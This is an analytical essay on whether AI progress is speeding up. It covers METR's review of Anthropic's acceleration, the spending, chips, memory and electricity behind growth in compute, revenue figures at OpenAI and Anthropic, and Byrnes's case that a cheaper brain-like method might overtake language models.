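The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x comes from models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders who look only at released models see less acceleration and cannot check the points that matter most.

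The drop to 1.4x is the more troubling result. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have started behind its rivals and caught up, which would make its own scores rise faster even if nobody in the industry had found a faster way to make progress. METR lists the unusually low growth of 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

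The curve may also contain a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found a good fit with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump plus a gentler acceleration is harder to rule out. To repeat a jump that came from moving to a larger model, Anthropic would have to build another, larger family. So the size of the jump affects how much of the doubling can continue without more compute.

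METR's evidence on the cause is weaker than its evidence on speed. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's speed is different from the company's. The estimate could still be consistent with a 1.7-fold speedup overall, if a team did 45% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed.

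The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, and left open how much AI contributed. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because METR's confident finding is about training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR saw data on headcount and experiments, but readers cannot tell how it weighed them. METR's result also surprised some informed observers. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's higher number carries some weight because METR had access he did not have, even though it had to leave out most of its reasons.

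### From benchmarks to real research

AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR says this may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues this more strongly. By a common rule of thumb, a five-point rise in the capability index doubles the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's index has recently risen about 29 points a year, which implies a doubling about every two months, compared with about every four months at the earlier rate.

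Naam compares such extrapolations with records that OpenAI and Google have released of how their agents perform on their researchers' work. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capability index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

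Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the index-based estimates are still three or four times too long. The growth rate matters more for this question than the gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress.

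But an agent can speed up a job without finishing it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. A researcher who hands over dozens of ten-minute jobs a day, and fixes the ones that fail, may get through far more work even if the agents' horizon stays short. Naam's data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic. Anthropic has not published equivalent records, which Naam considers irresponsible for a company that makes such claims about its own speed. METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated real-world gains. So far, the acceleration is well supported for tasks with clear answers but uncertain for research as a whole.

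### What this does to the 2025 argument

Ord argues that the compute behind recent gains cannot keep growing at the same rate, and that progress will therefore slow. METR's finding casts doubt only on the second claim. Progress can speed up while compute grows no faster than before, so slower compute growth does not have to slow progress by the same amount.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the old pace of progress was 1, with growth in compute supplying 0.6 and better methods 0.4. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two contributions add up. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times the old pace and compute still contributes 0.6, better methods contribute 1.3. Ord guessed that scaling would become perhaps half as important, which would cut compute's contribution to 0.3. Progress would still run at 1.6 times the old pace, or 1.3 times if compute stopped growing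 entirely.

With the lower estimate of 1.4x, better methods contribute 0.8. If compute's contribution halves, progress is 1.1, about its earlier rate, and if it ends, progress is 0.8, a slowdown of a fifth. METR's figure for all developers is therefore compatible with a mild version of Ord's forecast, but its headline figure is not.

The calculation has one generous assumption, which is that better methods keep coming at the same rate when compute stops growing.

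### Why better methods may need more compute

Researchers discover methods mostly by trying them. To test a new mix of training text or a change in a model's design, they train one small model with the change and another without it, then compare the losses. They then test promising ideas in larger runs, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Each stage needs chips. If AI assistants produce ten times as many ideas but the laboratory has no more chips, most of the ideas have to wait, and the assistants' extra help is useful only for choosing the best ones.

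In a simple model, the part of the work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster research can go. If waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time, AI assistants that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. If it takes a quarter, they could quadruple it. A twofold speedup could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results rule out the strongest form of this worry, which some economists have held, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without chips becoming the limit. He still finds it plausible that chips will become the limit later, which he says was always the more credible version of the worry. He also notes that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as when developers began to scale RL, rather than from greater effort. That kind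 of speed-up might fade once the easy gains are gone, as Ord expects for RL.

Some methods might also work only at scales nobody has tried yet. Davidson argues that if much algorithmic progress depends on such methods, it would slow when training runs stopped growing, however many researchers or agents were searching for new methods. Algorithmic progress would then depend on compute much more than the calculation assumes.

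METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can also check this part of the review least, because Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. A year is also a short period for testing Ord's argument, because he expected most of the slowdown in 2027 or later.

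OpenAI expects the faster progress to continue. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, by analogy with the sudden run of mathematical results. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a model can produce a proof by thinking and a program can check it using only a few more tokens. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning research relies more on experiments. The number of available chips would therefore still limit how many good ideas could be tested.

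AI assistance also uses compute, as the fortyfold rise in the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents showed. If research at Anthropic has sped up for similar reasons, some of the progress that seems to have come without faster growth in compute came from compute that METR's finding on training runs does not cover. Spending on AI assistance starts from a small base, as spending on RL did in 2024, and it cannot grow fortyfold many more times before it rivals the cost of training.

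## How long money, chips and power can carry the growth

Larger training runs, longer answers and AI research assistants all need chips. When returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, so the number of gains left depends on how many more tenfold increases companies can afford and suppliers can deliver. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, which is a tenfold increase about every 20 months.

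### What the largest buyers spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the world's AI hardware. They use some of it for their own models and rent the rest to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. After reporting first-quarter earnings in 2026, they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware calculated that this was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025.

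The table shows the plans through the year. The April figures come from AllMind's *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge*, and the others come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Company | January plan | April plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion |
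| Meta | $115–135 billion | $125–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $190 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $695–725 billion | $720–740 billion |

The top of the range rose only from $725 billion in April to $740 billion by October, because Microsoft's cut offset more than half of the increases at Amazon and Google. Microsoft blamed the last $5 billion of its cut on other companies delivering capacity late. The totals also include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter.

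Until recently these companies could pay for nearly all of this out of profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)). Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering a $95 billion sale (Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026)). After the third-quarter results the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day. Investors are still supplying money, but the companies depend on them much more than they did a year ago.

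Spending will probably keep rising in 2027, though more slowly. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, which is 37% above the middle of the October range. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, 59% above the middle of that range. At that level, the companies would be about $163 billion short of covering the cost from their own cash.

### One more tenfold increase in spending

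If spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. At that rate, spending grows about tenfold every four years. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so spending would rise from 0.6% of today's world output in 2026 to about 6% in 2030, which would be enormous but not impossible. Another tenfold increase would take it to about 60%, more than twice what the whole world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. That could happen only if AI had already made the world economy several times larger.

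Epoch AI has estimated that chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. If that continues, a dollar will buy about 2.9 times as much compute after four years, and ten times the spending will buy about 29 times as much, or about one and a half tenfold increases. The next table combines the 30% improvement with three rates of growth in spending.

| Yearly growth in spending | Basis | Years to tenfold spending | Years to tenfold compute | Yearly spending when compute is tenfold |
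|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | Plans for 2026 | 4.0 | 2.8 | $3.5 trillion |
| 59% | Bank of America's highest estimate for 2027 | 4.9 | 3.2 | $3.2 trillion |
| 37% | Fitzgerald's $1 trillion in 2027 | 7.3 | 4.0 | $2.6 trillion |

Even in the top row, the compute that companies buy each year grows about 2.3-fold annually, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold. A developer can close the gap for a while by giving its largest run a bigger share of its chips. If that share started at 2%, it would have to reach about 18% after four years, leaving less for customers and experiments. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL requires a 5.5-fold increase in total training compute, which would take about two years to supply even at 2.3-fold annual growth.

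### Memory and electricity

The calculation assumes that suppliers can keep up with demand. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, to hold a model's weights and cached results. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and they need years to build a new factory. When buyers want more memory than these companies can make, the price rises and part of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more hardware. Suppose memory makes up a third of the cost of a server and doubles in price. The server then costs a third more, so a 77% rise in spending buys only 33% more servers. Capital spending can therefore rise partly because of a shortage.

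Much of the capacity that companies are ordering now will also arrive in 2028 or later. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google-designed chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)). Meta will begin leasing two large data-centre projects, in Texas and Louisiana, in 2028 and 2029. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Orders like these make a sudden stop before 2028 less likely, since many buyers must pay whether or not they use the capacity.

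Electricity sets a harder limit on the fastest-growing companies. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. If it kept tripling each year, OpenAI would need about 17 gigawatts in 2027, 51 in 2028 and 460 in 2030, nearly as much as the whole United States uses on average today. If chips' calculation per watt doubled every two years, OpenAI could triple its calculation each year and need only about 80 gigawatts in 2030, a sixth of average American use. OpenAI might manage two or three more years of tripling, but is unlikely to manage five.

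### Whether compute and revenue rise together

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, uses those power figures to argue that the growth pays for itself. As compute grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion. She argues that more compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. She is confident that OpenAI would have grown even faster with more compute.

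Over the two years compute rose 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold. Ord doubted that compute was driving revenue, because such close proportion would then be a remarkable coincidence. In the scaling laws for pretraining, a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to a power of about −0.05, so halving the loss takes about 20 doublings of compute, or a factor of about a million. Revenue also depends on competitors, on how many new customers remain, and on the shift from a single training bill to a cost for every answer. He suspected instead that revenue was driving compute, and suggested that OpenAI might be charging just enough for its revenue to keep pace with its investment.

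Part of Friar's claim is more plausible than Ord allows in his reply. She writes that OpenAI's "ability to serve customers" tracks its compute. A company with more demand than chips can sell about three times as many answers when it gets three times as many chips, even if its models don't improve. Revenue would then follow compute closely as long as demand exceeded supply. But this doesn't show whether a tenfold larger training run would earn back its cost, which Ord doubts.

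The revenue reports of 2026 provide a partial test, though those for OpenAI come from unnamed sources.

| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $16.96 billion | Anthropic's amended filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10 billion | Unconfirmed, one unnamed source |
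| OpenAI, annualised, September | almost $50 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November | $50 billion | Unconfirmed, unnamed sources |

Reporters had earlier put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* (2026) gives a lower figure from a Reuters source, but this need not mean that sales fell. According to the Financial Times, as relayed in *Выручка OpenAI оказалась на $20 млрд ниже прежних оценок* (2026), investors had reached the higher figure by trying to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so the two companies' totals are not directly comparable.

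To triple again in 2026, OpenAI's revenue would need to reach about $60 billion by the end of December. At the end of November it was $50 billion, about 2.5 times its level at the start of the year. Third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year before (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)), so the tripling trend held for most of the year and then weakened. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts the November figure nearly 20% below OpenAI's outlook and attributes the shortfall largely to a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. If that is right, weak demand limited revenue in the autumn, and more chips would not have helped much.

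Testing Friar's claim also requires OpenAI's compute for 2026, but her next post on the subject, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026), gives no new totals. It is mostly about getting more useful work from each unit of compute, for example with Jalapeño, the company's first chip of its own. In February, Nick Laing, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that OpenAI would never publish the matching charts again because the pattern would not last. His prediction has held so far, but OpenAI would not normally publish a full year's figures until after the year ends.

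Anthropic's accounts are a better test because they show both spending and revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, while revenue rose fourteenfold. Compute fell from 201% of revenue to 55% (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). So revenue can grow far faster than compute spending, which contradicts both the idea that the two grow in fixed proportion and the more pessimistic idea that customers never value new models as much as they cost. But the gain partly reversed in the third quarter, when quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140% to 47% and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)).

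Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to rivals' stronger models and to Anthropic releases that users disliked, and mentions claims that usage falls in the summer. OpenAI's autumn looks similar. Customers seem to pay for the best model available, and a developer can spend much more on compute and still lose revenue to a competitor that spent even more. If so, each company has a reason to keep buying compute even when the industry gains little from it. That would keep compute growth going longer than the returns alone would justify, as long as investors accept the losses.

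### What the AI companies have promised to pay

OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to the same Hindustan Times report. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $190 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises leaked accounts that show OpenAI with $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of total costs in 2025. Revenue of $50 billion a year would have to almost quadruple just to match the compute bill. That would take a little over a year if revenue tripled every year, and more than three years if it grew 50% a year.

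OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. At that rate the money would last about three years, but its compute payments are due to grow. The loss per dollar of revenue did shrink, from $1.50 to $1.09.

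Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, over periods of up to 20 years. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, almost exactly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised another $107.3 billion in November through its initial public offering and a sale of shares to a group of chip and cloud companies.

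Anthropic can therefore survive a bad year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a company that planned for revenue to grow 10x a year would go bankrupt if it grew only 5x. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly 10x a year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026)). The third quarter's 47% growth, continued for a year, comes to 4.7x. Because companies order compute years ahead, expected revenue drives compute at least as much as compute drives revenue, and a forecast that is too high leaves them paying for unused chips.

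The companies that own the chips need the revenue too. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between 7 and 40. If companies spend $1 trillion in those proportions and the data centres last 20 years, the equipment and data centres together lose about $126 billion of their value each year. Anthropic and OpenAI together now bring in about $118 billion a year, which would not quite cover that loss on a single year's purchases, before any electricity, staff or profit. This comparison is too harsh, because the same equipment also serves search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Google's cloud revenue alone doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter. But it gives an idea of how much AI revenue would have to grow to support several trillion dollars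 of spending a year.

### Ord's forecast

In the February 2026 thread that Tremlett and Ord opened, Ben West asked about Ord's guess that compute would become roughly half as important to progress, and whether its contribution would halve again with each generation of models. Ord answered that the path was hard to describe because pretraining, RL and inference each behave differently, and that he was not predicting that progress would be half as fast at any particular date. He expected progress to slow a little in 2026, partly because a large batch of new compute was about to arrive, and appreciably in 2027 and after.

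The spending projection roughly matches Ord's guess that compute's contribution will fall by half. With logarithmic returns, compute's yearly contribution is proportional to the logarithm of its yearly growth. If training compute has been growing fourfold a year, twofold growth would therefore contribute half as much. With chips improving by 30% a year, the three spending rates give compute growth of 2.3-fold, 2.1-fold and 1.8-fold a year, or 60%, 53% and 42% of the old contribution. The match is only approximate, since the largest training runs can outgrow total spending for a few years, but it suggests that limits on spending alone could produce about the slowdown Ord expects. Better methods could still keep overall progress faster than that.

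Ord also expected developers to settle on a balanced split of compute, perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference. With logarithmic returns, the best split gives each use a share proportional to what it gains from a tenfold increase. At 3:1:2, a budget of $600 million puts $300 million into pretraining, $100 million into RL and $200 million into inference. Spending 1% more on pretraining then costs $3 million and gains three times as much as spending 1% more on RL, which costs $1 million, so moving money between them would gain nothing.

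These proportions match Ord's earlier exchange rates of 100x pretraining to 1,000x inference to 1,000,000x RL, which imply that a tenfold increase in each brings gains in the ratio 3:2:1. The mix therefore depends on the same few charts as the exchange rates. If better methods have doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, as Denain thinks possible, the ratio becomes 3:2:2 and RL's share rises from 17% to 29%. Ord expected pretraining's share to fall as developers ran out of high-quality text. He also suspected that, before then, they would return to pretraining for whatever gains it still offered, and the fall in the perplexity of OpenAI's models during 2026 suggests that OpenAI did.

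Ord accepted that new kinds of scaling were possible, but he thought the limits on the current ones should lower confidence that a replacement would arrive in time. A slowdown in 2027 could also come from deliberate pauses in training. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training in 2026 for safety and security reasons, and outsiders who see only later or weaker releases could mistake such a pause for a shortage of money or chips.

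## Whether a cheaper, brain-like method could overtake

If growth in compute slows, other approaches to AI will have more time to catch up with language models. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute expects one of them, brain-like AGI, to replace language models altogether. He thinks brain-like AGI would be extremely dangerous, hopes the people trying to build it keep failing, and studies it so that safety research can start early.

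### What Byrnes expects

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes wrote that he expects no amount of scaling, RL or supporting software to get language models to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term to mean a system that can do what people do without outside help. His example is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing its revenue to $1 billion a year. He thought the models of 2025 were nowhere near this.

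Byrnes's main reason is that language models get their ability from pretraining, which he calls imitative learning because the model learns what a person would write next in a given situation and then writes the same thing itself. This quickly gives a model a great deal of ability, but he thinks the gains run out near the edge of what people already know. People, by contrast, ask what a sentence means when they don't understand it, instead of starting to repeat it. Children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

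Byrnes takes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that a better algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks they all run the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and plan. The cortex's design has hardly changed since people lived by hunting and gathering, yet people have since developed farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and their developers make up for with compute and engineering. Nobody knows what the algorithm is, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do.

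Byrnes also guesses that a human-level system using the algorithm could run, and even learn from scratch, on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the training compute of the largest language models of 2022. Once a system of this kind could do anything impressive, he expects that 0 to 30 person-years of further work would make it superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. In 2025 he thought the method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

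The brain proves that some algorithm can do what people do, but not that language models can't, or that engineers could run the brain's algorithm cheaply on computer chips.

### His view after better coding agents

In an interview in early 2026, a software engineer told Byrnes that he would rather use coding agents than hire another engineer. Byrnes had not installed one himself but believed the reports. He said that if he had been forced to guess beforehand how much language models could do, the result would probably have surprised him. He had also stopped saying that they would "plateau", pointing out that chess engines have never plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess.

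Byrnes now says that language models will stay weaker than people at certain things, above all at building new ideas on other new ideas over a long time. People started with no textbooks and invented mathematics, science and the world economy over thousands of years. He thinks millions of language models sealed in a box for as long, with no new training data, would not do the same. A model can work with a new idea while the idea is in the text it is reading, but most of its knowledge is in its weights, which don't change as it works. He attributes the success of coding agents to the huge amount of published code and to the money companies have spent on training for that one skill. If he spent a year inventing an odd programming language and never put it online, he would expect to be better at using it than a coding agent.

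He also thinks that RL adds little to what imitation provides. He cited a paper in which ordinary models given a thousand attempts usually found the answers that RL-trained models gave on their first. That improvement amounts to about ten bits of information, far less than pretraining supplies. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that RL often gave no advantage once a model had 1,024 attempts.

OpenAI's models produced new mathematical proofs later in 2026, which counts against the simplest version of Byrnes's view. The proofs don't refute the narrower version, which is about knowledge that accumulates over years, but that version is harder to test. Byrnes said he didn't know whether the remaining gaps would soon close or were a sign that language models were the wrong tool.

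### The brain's compute compared with Grok 4's

How little computation a brain-like method could need depends partly on how much the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He started from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and estimated that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, which he thinks probably covers learning as well.

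Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He cautioned that he was not a neuroscientist and that the science was far from settled.

If a human brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as much. xAI has not published a figure, but the estimate is plausible. Grok 4's 200,000 chips would need 58 days to do that much calculation if each did 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

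The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power. Its last column gives the cost of renting enough H100s to match the brain for an hour, assuming they run at full speed and cost about $3 an hour each. That price follows from a training run that Byrnes describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026).

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP a second | FLOP in 32 years | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple | Chip rent per hour |
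|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000x | $0.03 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000x | $0.30 |
| More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500x | $3 |
| High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5x | $300 |
| Carlsmith gives under 10% to needing more | 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005x | $3 million |

The uncertainty is wide enough that a brain-like method could have an overwhelming cost advantage or none. If it needs 10^15 operations per second, a system as capable as METR's $120-an-hour engineer would cost $3 an hour to run, but at 10^17 it would cost more than the engineer.

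Byrnes's guess about training is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He expects developers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or roughly 10^22 FLOP. He argues that the number is low because engineers could implement the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its cells. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he compares this with software that imitates the Super Nintendo. A program that copied the console exactly struggled on a 3-gigahertz computer, 1,000 times as fast as the console. Programs that only had to run the games well enough worked on 25-megahertz computers, about eight times as fast as the console. This is a good reason to treat a cell-by-cell estimate as too high. But the programmers knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody yet knows this about the cortex.

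Other commenters on that post argued for 10^17. One said that AI chips are built to multiply dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse, so most of a chip's operations would be multiplications by zero. He added that moving the data in and out of memory would take about 100 gaming cards. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, thought each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP a second because the chemical processes behind learning are complex. Byrnes thinks a sensible design wouldn't copy the brain's synapses one for one, which would avoid much of this computation and data movement.

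The 500-fold gap is also between systems that have learned different things. Grok 4 learned something about nearly every subject people write about, while a 32-year-old knows a few well. For a closer match, one commenter compared GPT-3 with only the language areas of the cortex. He estimated 10^22 FLOP for 32 years of the brain's language learning and 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3, a gap of about 30-fold, and called the two "fairly close". He thought the brain's larger advantage was in data, since it learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much. Even Byrnes doubts that the brain does more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. A brain-like method might therefore save far less compute than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests, though it would still help where training data is scarce.

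### Evolution's head start

The lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a newborn's brain. If evolution was the equivalent of pretraining, counting only the years since birth is like counting only the last stage of Grok 4's training.

Byrnes answers that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits, and it has to describe the whole body. Ord estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold about 30 trillion bits, 5,000 times as many. Evolution could have passed on a wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of built-in rewards such as relief from hunger, but not large amounts of factual knowledge. It also could not have prepared people for physics or programming, which didn't exist yet.

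This answer rebuts the idea that babies are born with the equivalent of a pretrained model. It doesn't show that the wiring plan and learning rule were easy to find, because a short set of instructions can take an enormous search to discover. Evolution's compute is more like the compute developers use for experiments before settling on a design than the compute they use to train the finished model. If it took 10,000 trial runs of 10^24 FLOP each to find the right design, the search would use 10^28 FLOP, or 20 times Grok 4's total. Researchers can reason about designs and study real brains, so they should need far fewer trials than evolution did, but the lifetime figure can't be used to estimate how many.

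The cost of one run has not held researchers back so far. Performing 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of chip time, which costs about $830,000 at $3 an hour. Khatri and colleagues spent more than that on their experiments with RL. If 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match a brain, many organisations could already afford to train such a system but lack the algorithm.

### Conditions for overtaking

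A brain-like method could overtake language models because of their rising cost only if four things all happen.

1. Progress in language models slows before they become general enough to do most of what people do.
2. The brain-like method is much cheaper, even in its early versions.
3. Someone finds it before language models get there.
4. The companies that develop language models don't adopt it first.

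If each of the four conditions had an even chance and they were independent, all four would happen one time in sixteen. The even odds are invented. The conditions also aren't independent, because a longer slowdown leaves more time for the search, and a method that runs on a few chips is easier for outsiders to find and use. The true chance is therefore probably higher than multiplying the separate odds suggests.

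### Whether language models slow in time

Ord and Byrnes give different reasons to expect a slowdown. Ord's argument about money and chips implies that progress will slow but not stop. If language models would become general in five years at the current pace, they would take ten at half that pace, which would give other methods five more years to overtake them. If better algorithms keep progress closer to its current pace, as they seem to have done at Anthropic, other methods would have less time. Byrnes expects a limit that more money can't remove, so his argument doesn't depend on Ord's. Neither argument is evidence for the other, because expensive improvement might still lead to a general system.

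A reader of Byrnes's interview suggested a way around his limit. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, and the next version could train on what they had learned, as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that the models would also learn their own mistakes, grow more confident in them and eventually get worse. Another reader said that training a model on everything it writes should, in the ideal case, change nothing, since the model already predicts its own output perfectly. The first reader answered that the copies would also run experiments and have people review the results, so they would learn from more than their own writing.

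As with distillation, this depends on whether something outside the model can check the new knowledge. The rules of Go provided that check for AlphaGo Zero, and proof-checking software provides it for formal mathematics. Byrnes objects that human mathematicians built most of their subject without such software, by working out what made sense to them. He may be right that language models can't do that. But much of the work companies pay for comes with checks, or with customers who complain when it is wrong, so models could become very capable at that work even with this limit.

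### Whether an early version would be cheap

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Greenblatt doubts that anyone will go straight from nothing to an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. He expects early versions to need roughly 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's training compute. Only the largest companies could afford that, and they would have useful systems more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

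Byrnes uses the history of language models to argue that early versions of a brain-like method would be closer to the ideal. Researchers often credit better algorithms with large gains in training efficiency, including an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran small experiments on important innovations from that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest came from two changes that help more as models grow. Developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they corrected how they balance a model's size against the amount of training text.

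From this, Byrnes concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than tenfold since the Transformer became standard. He checks his account against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the chips for 2.5, and better training text for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

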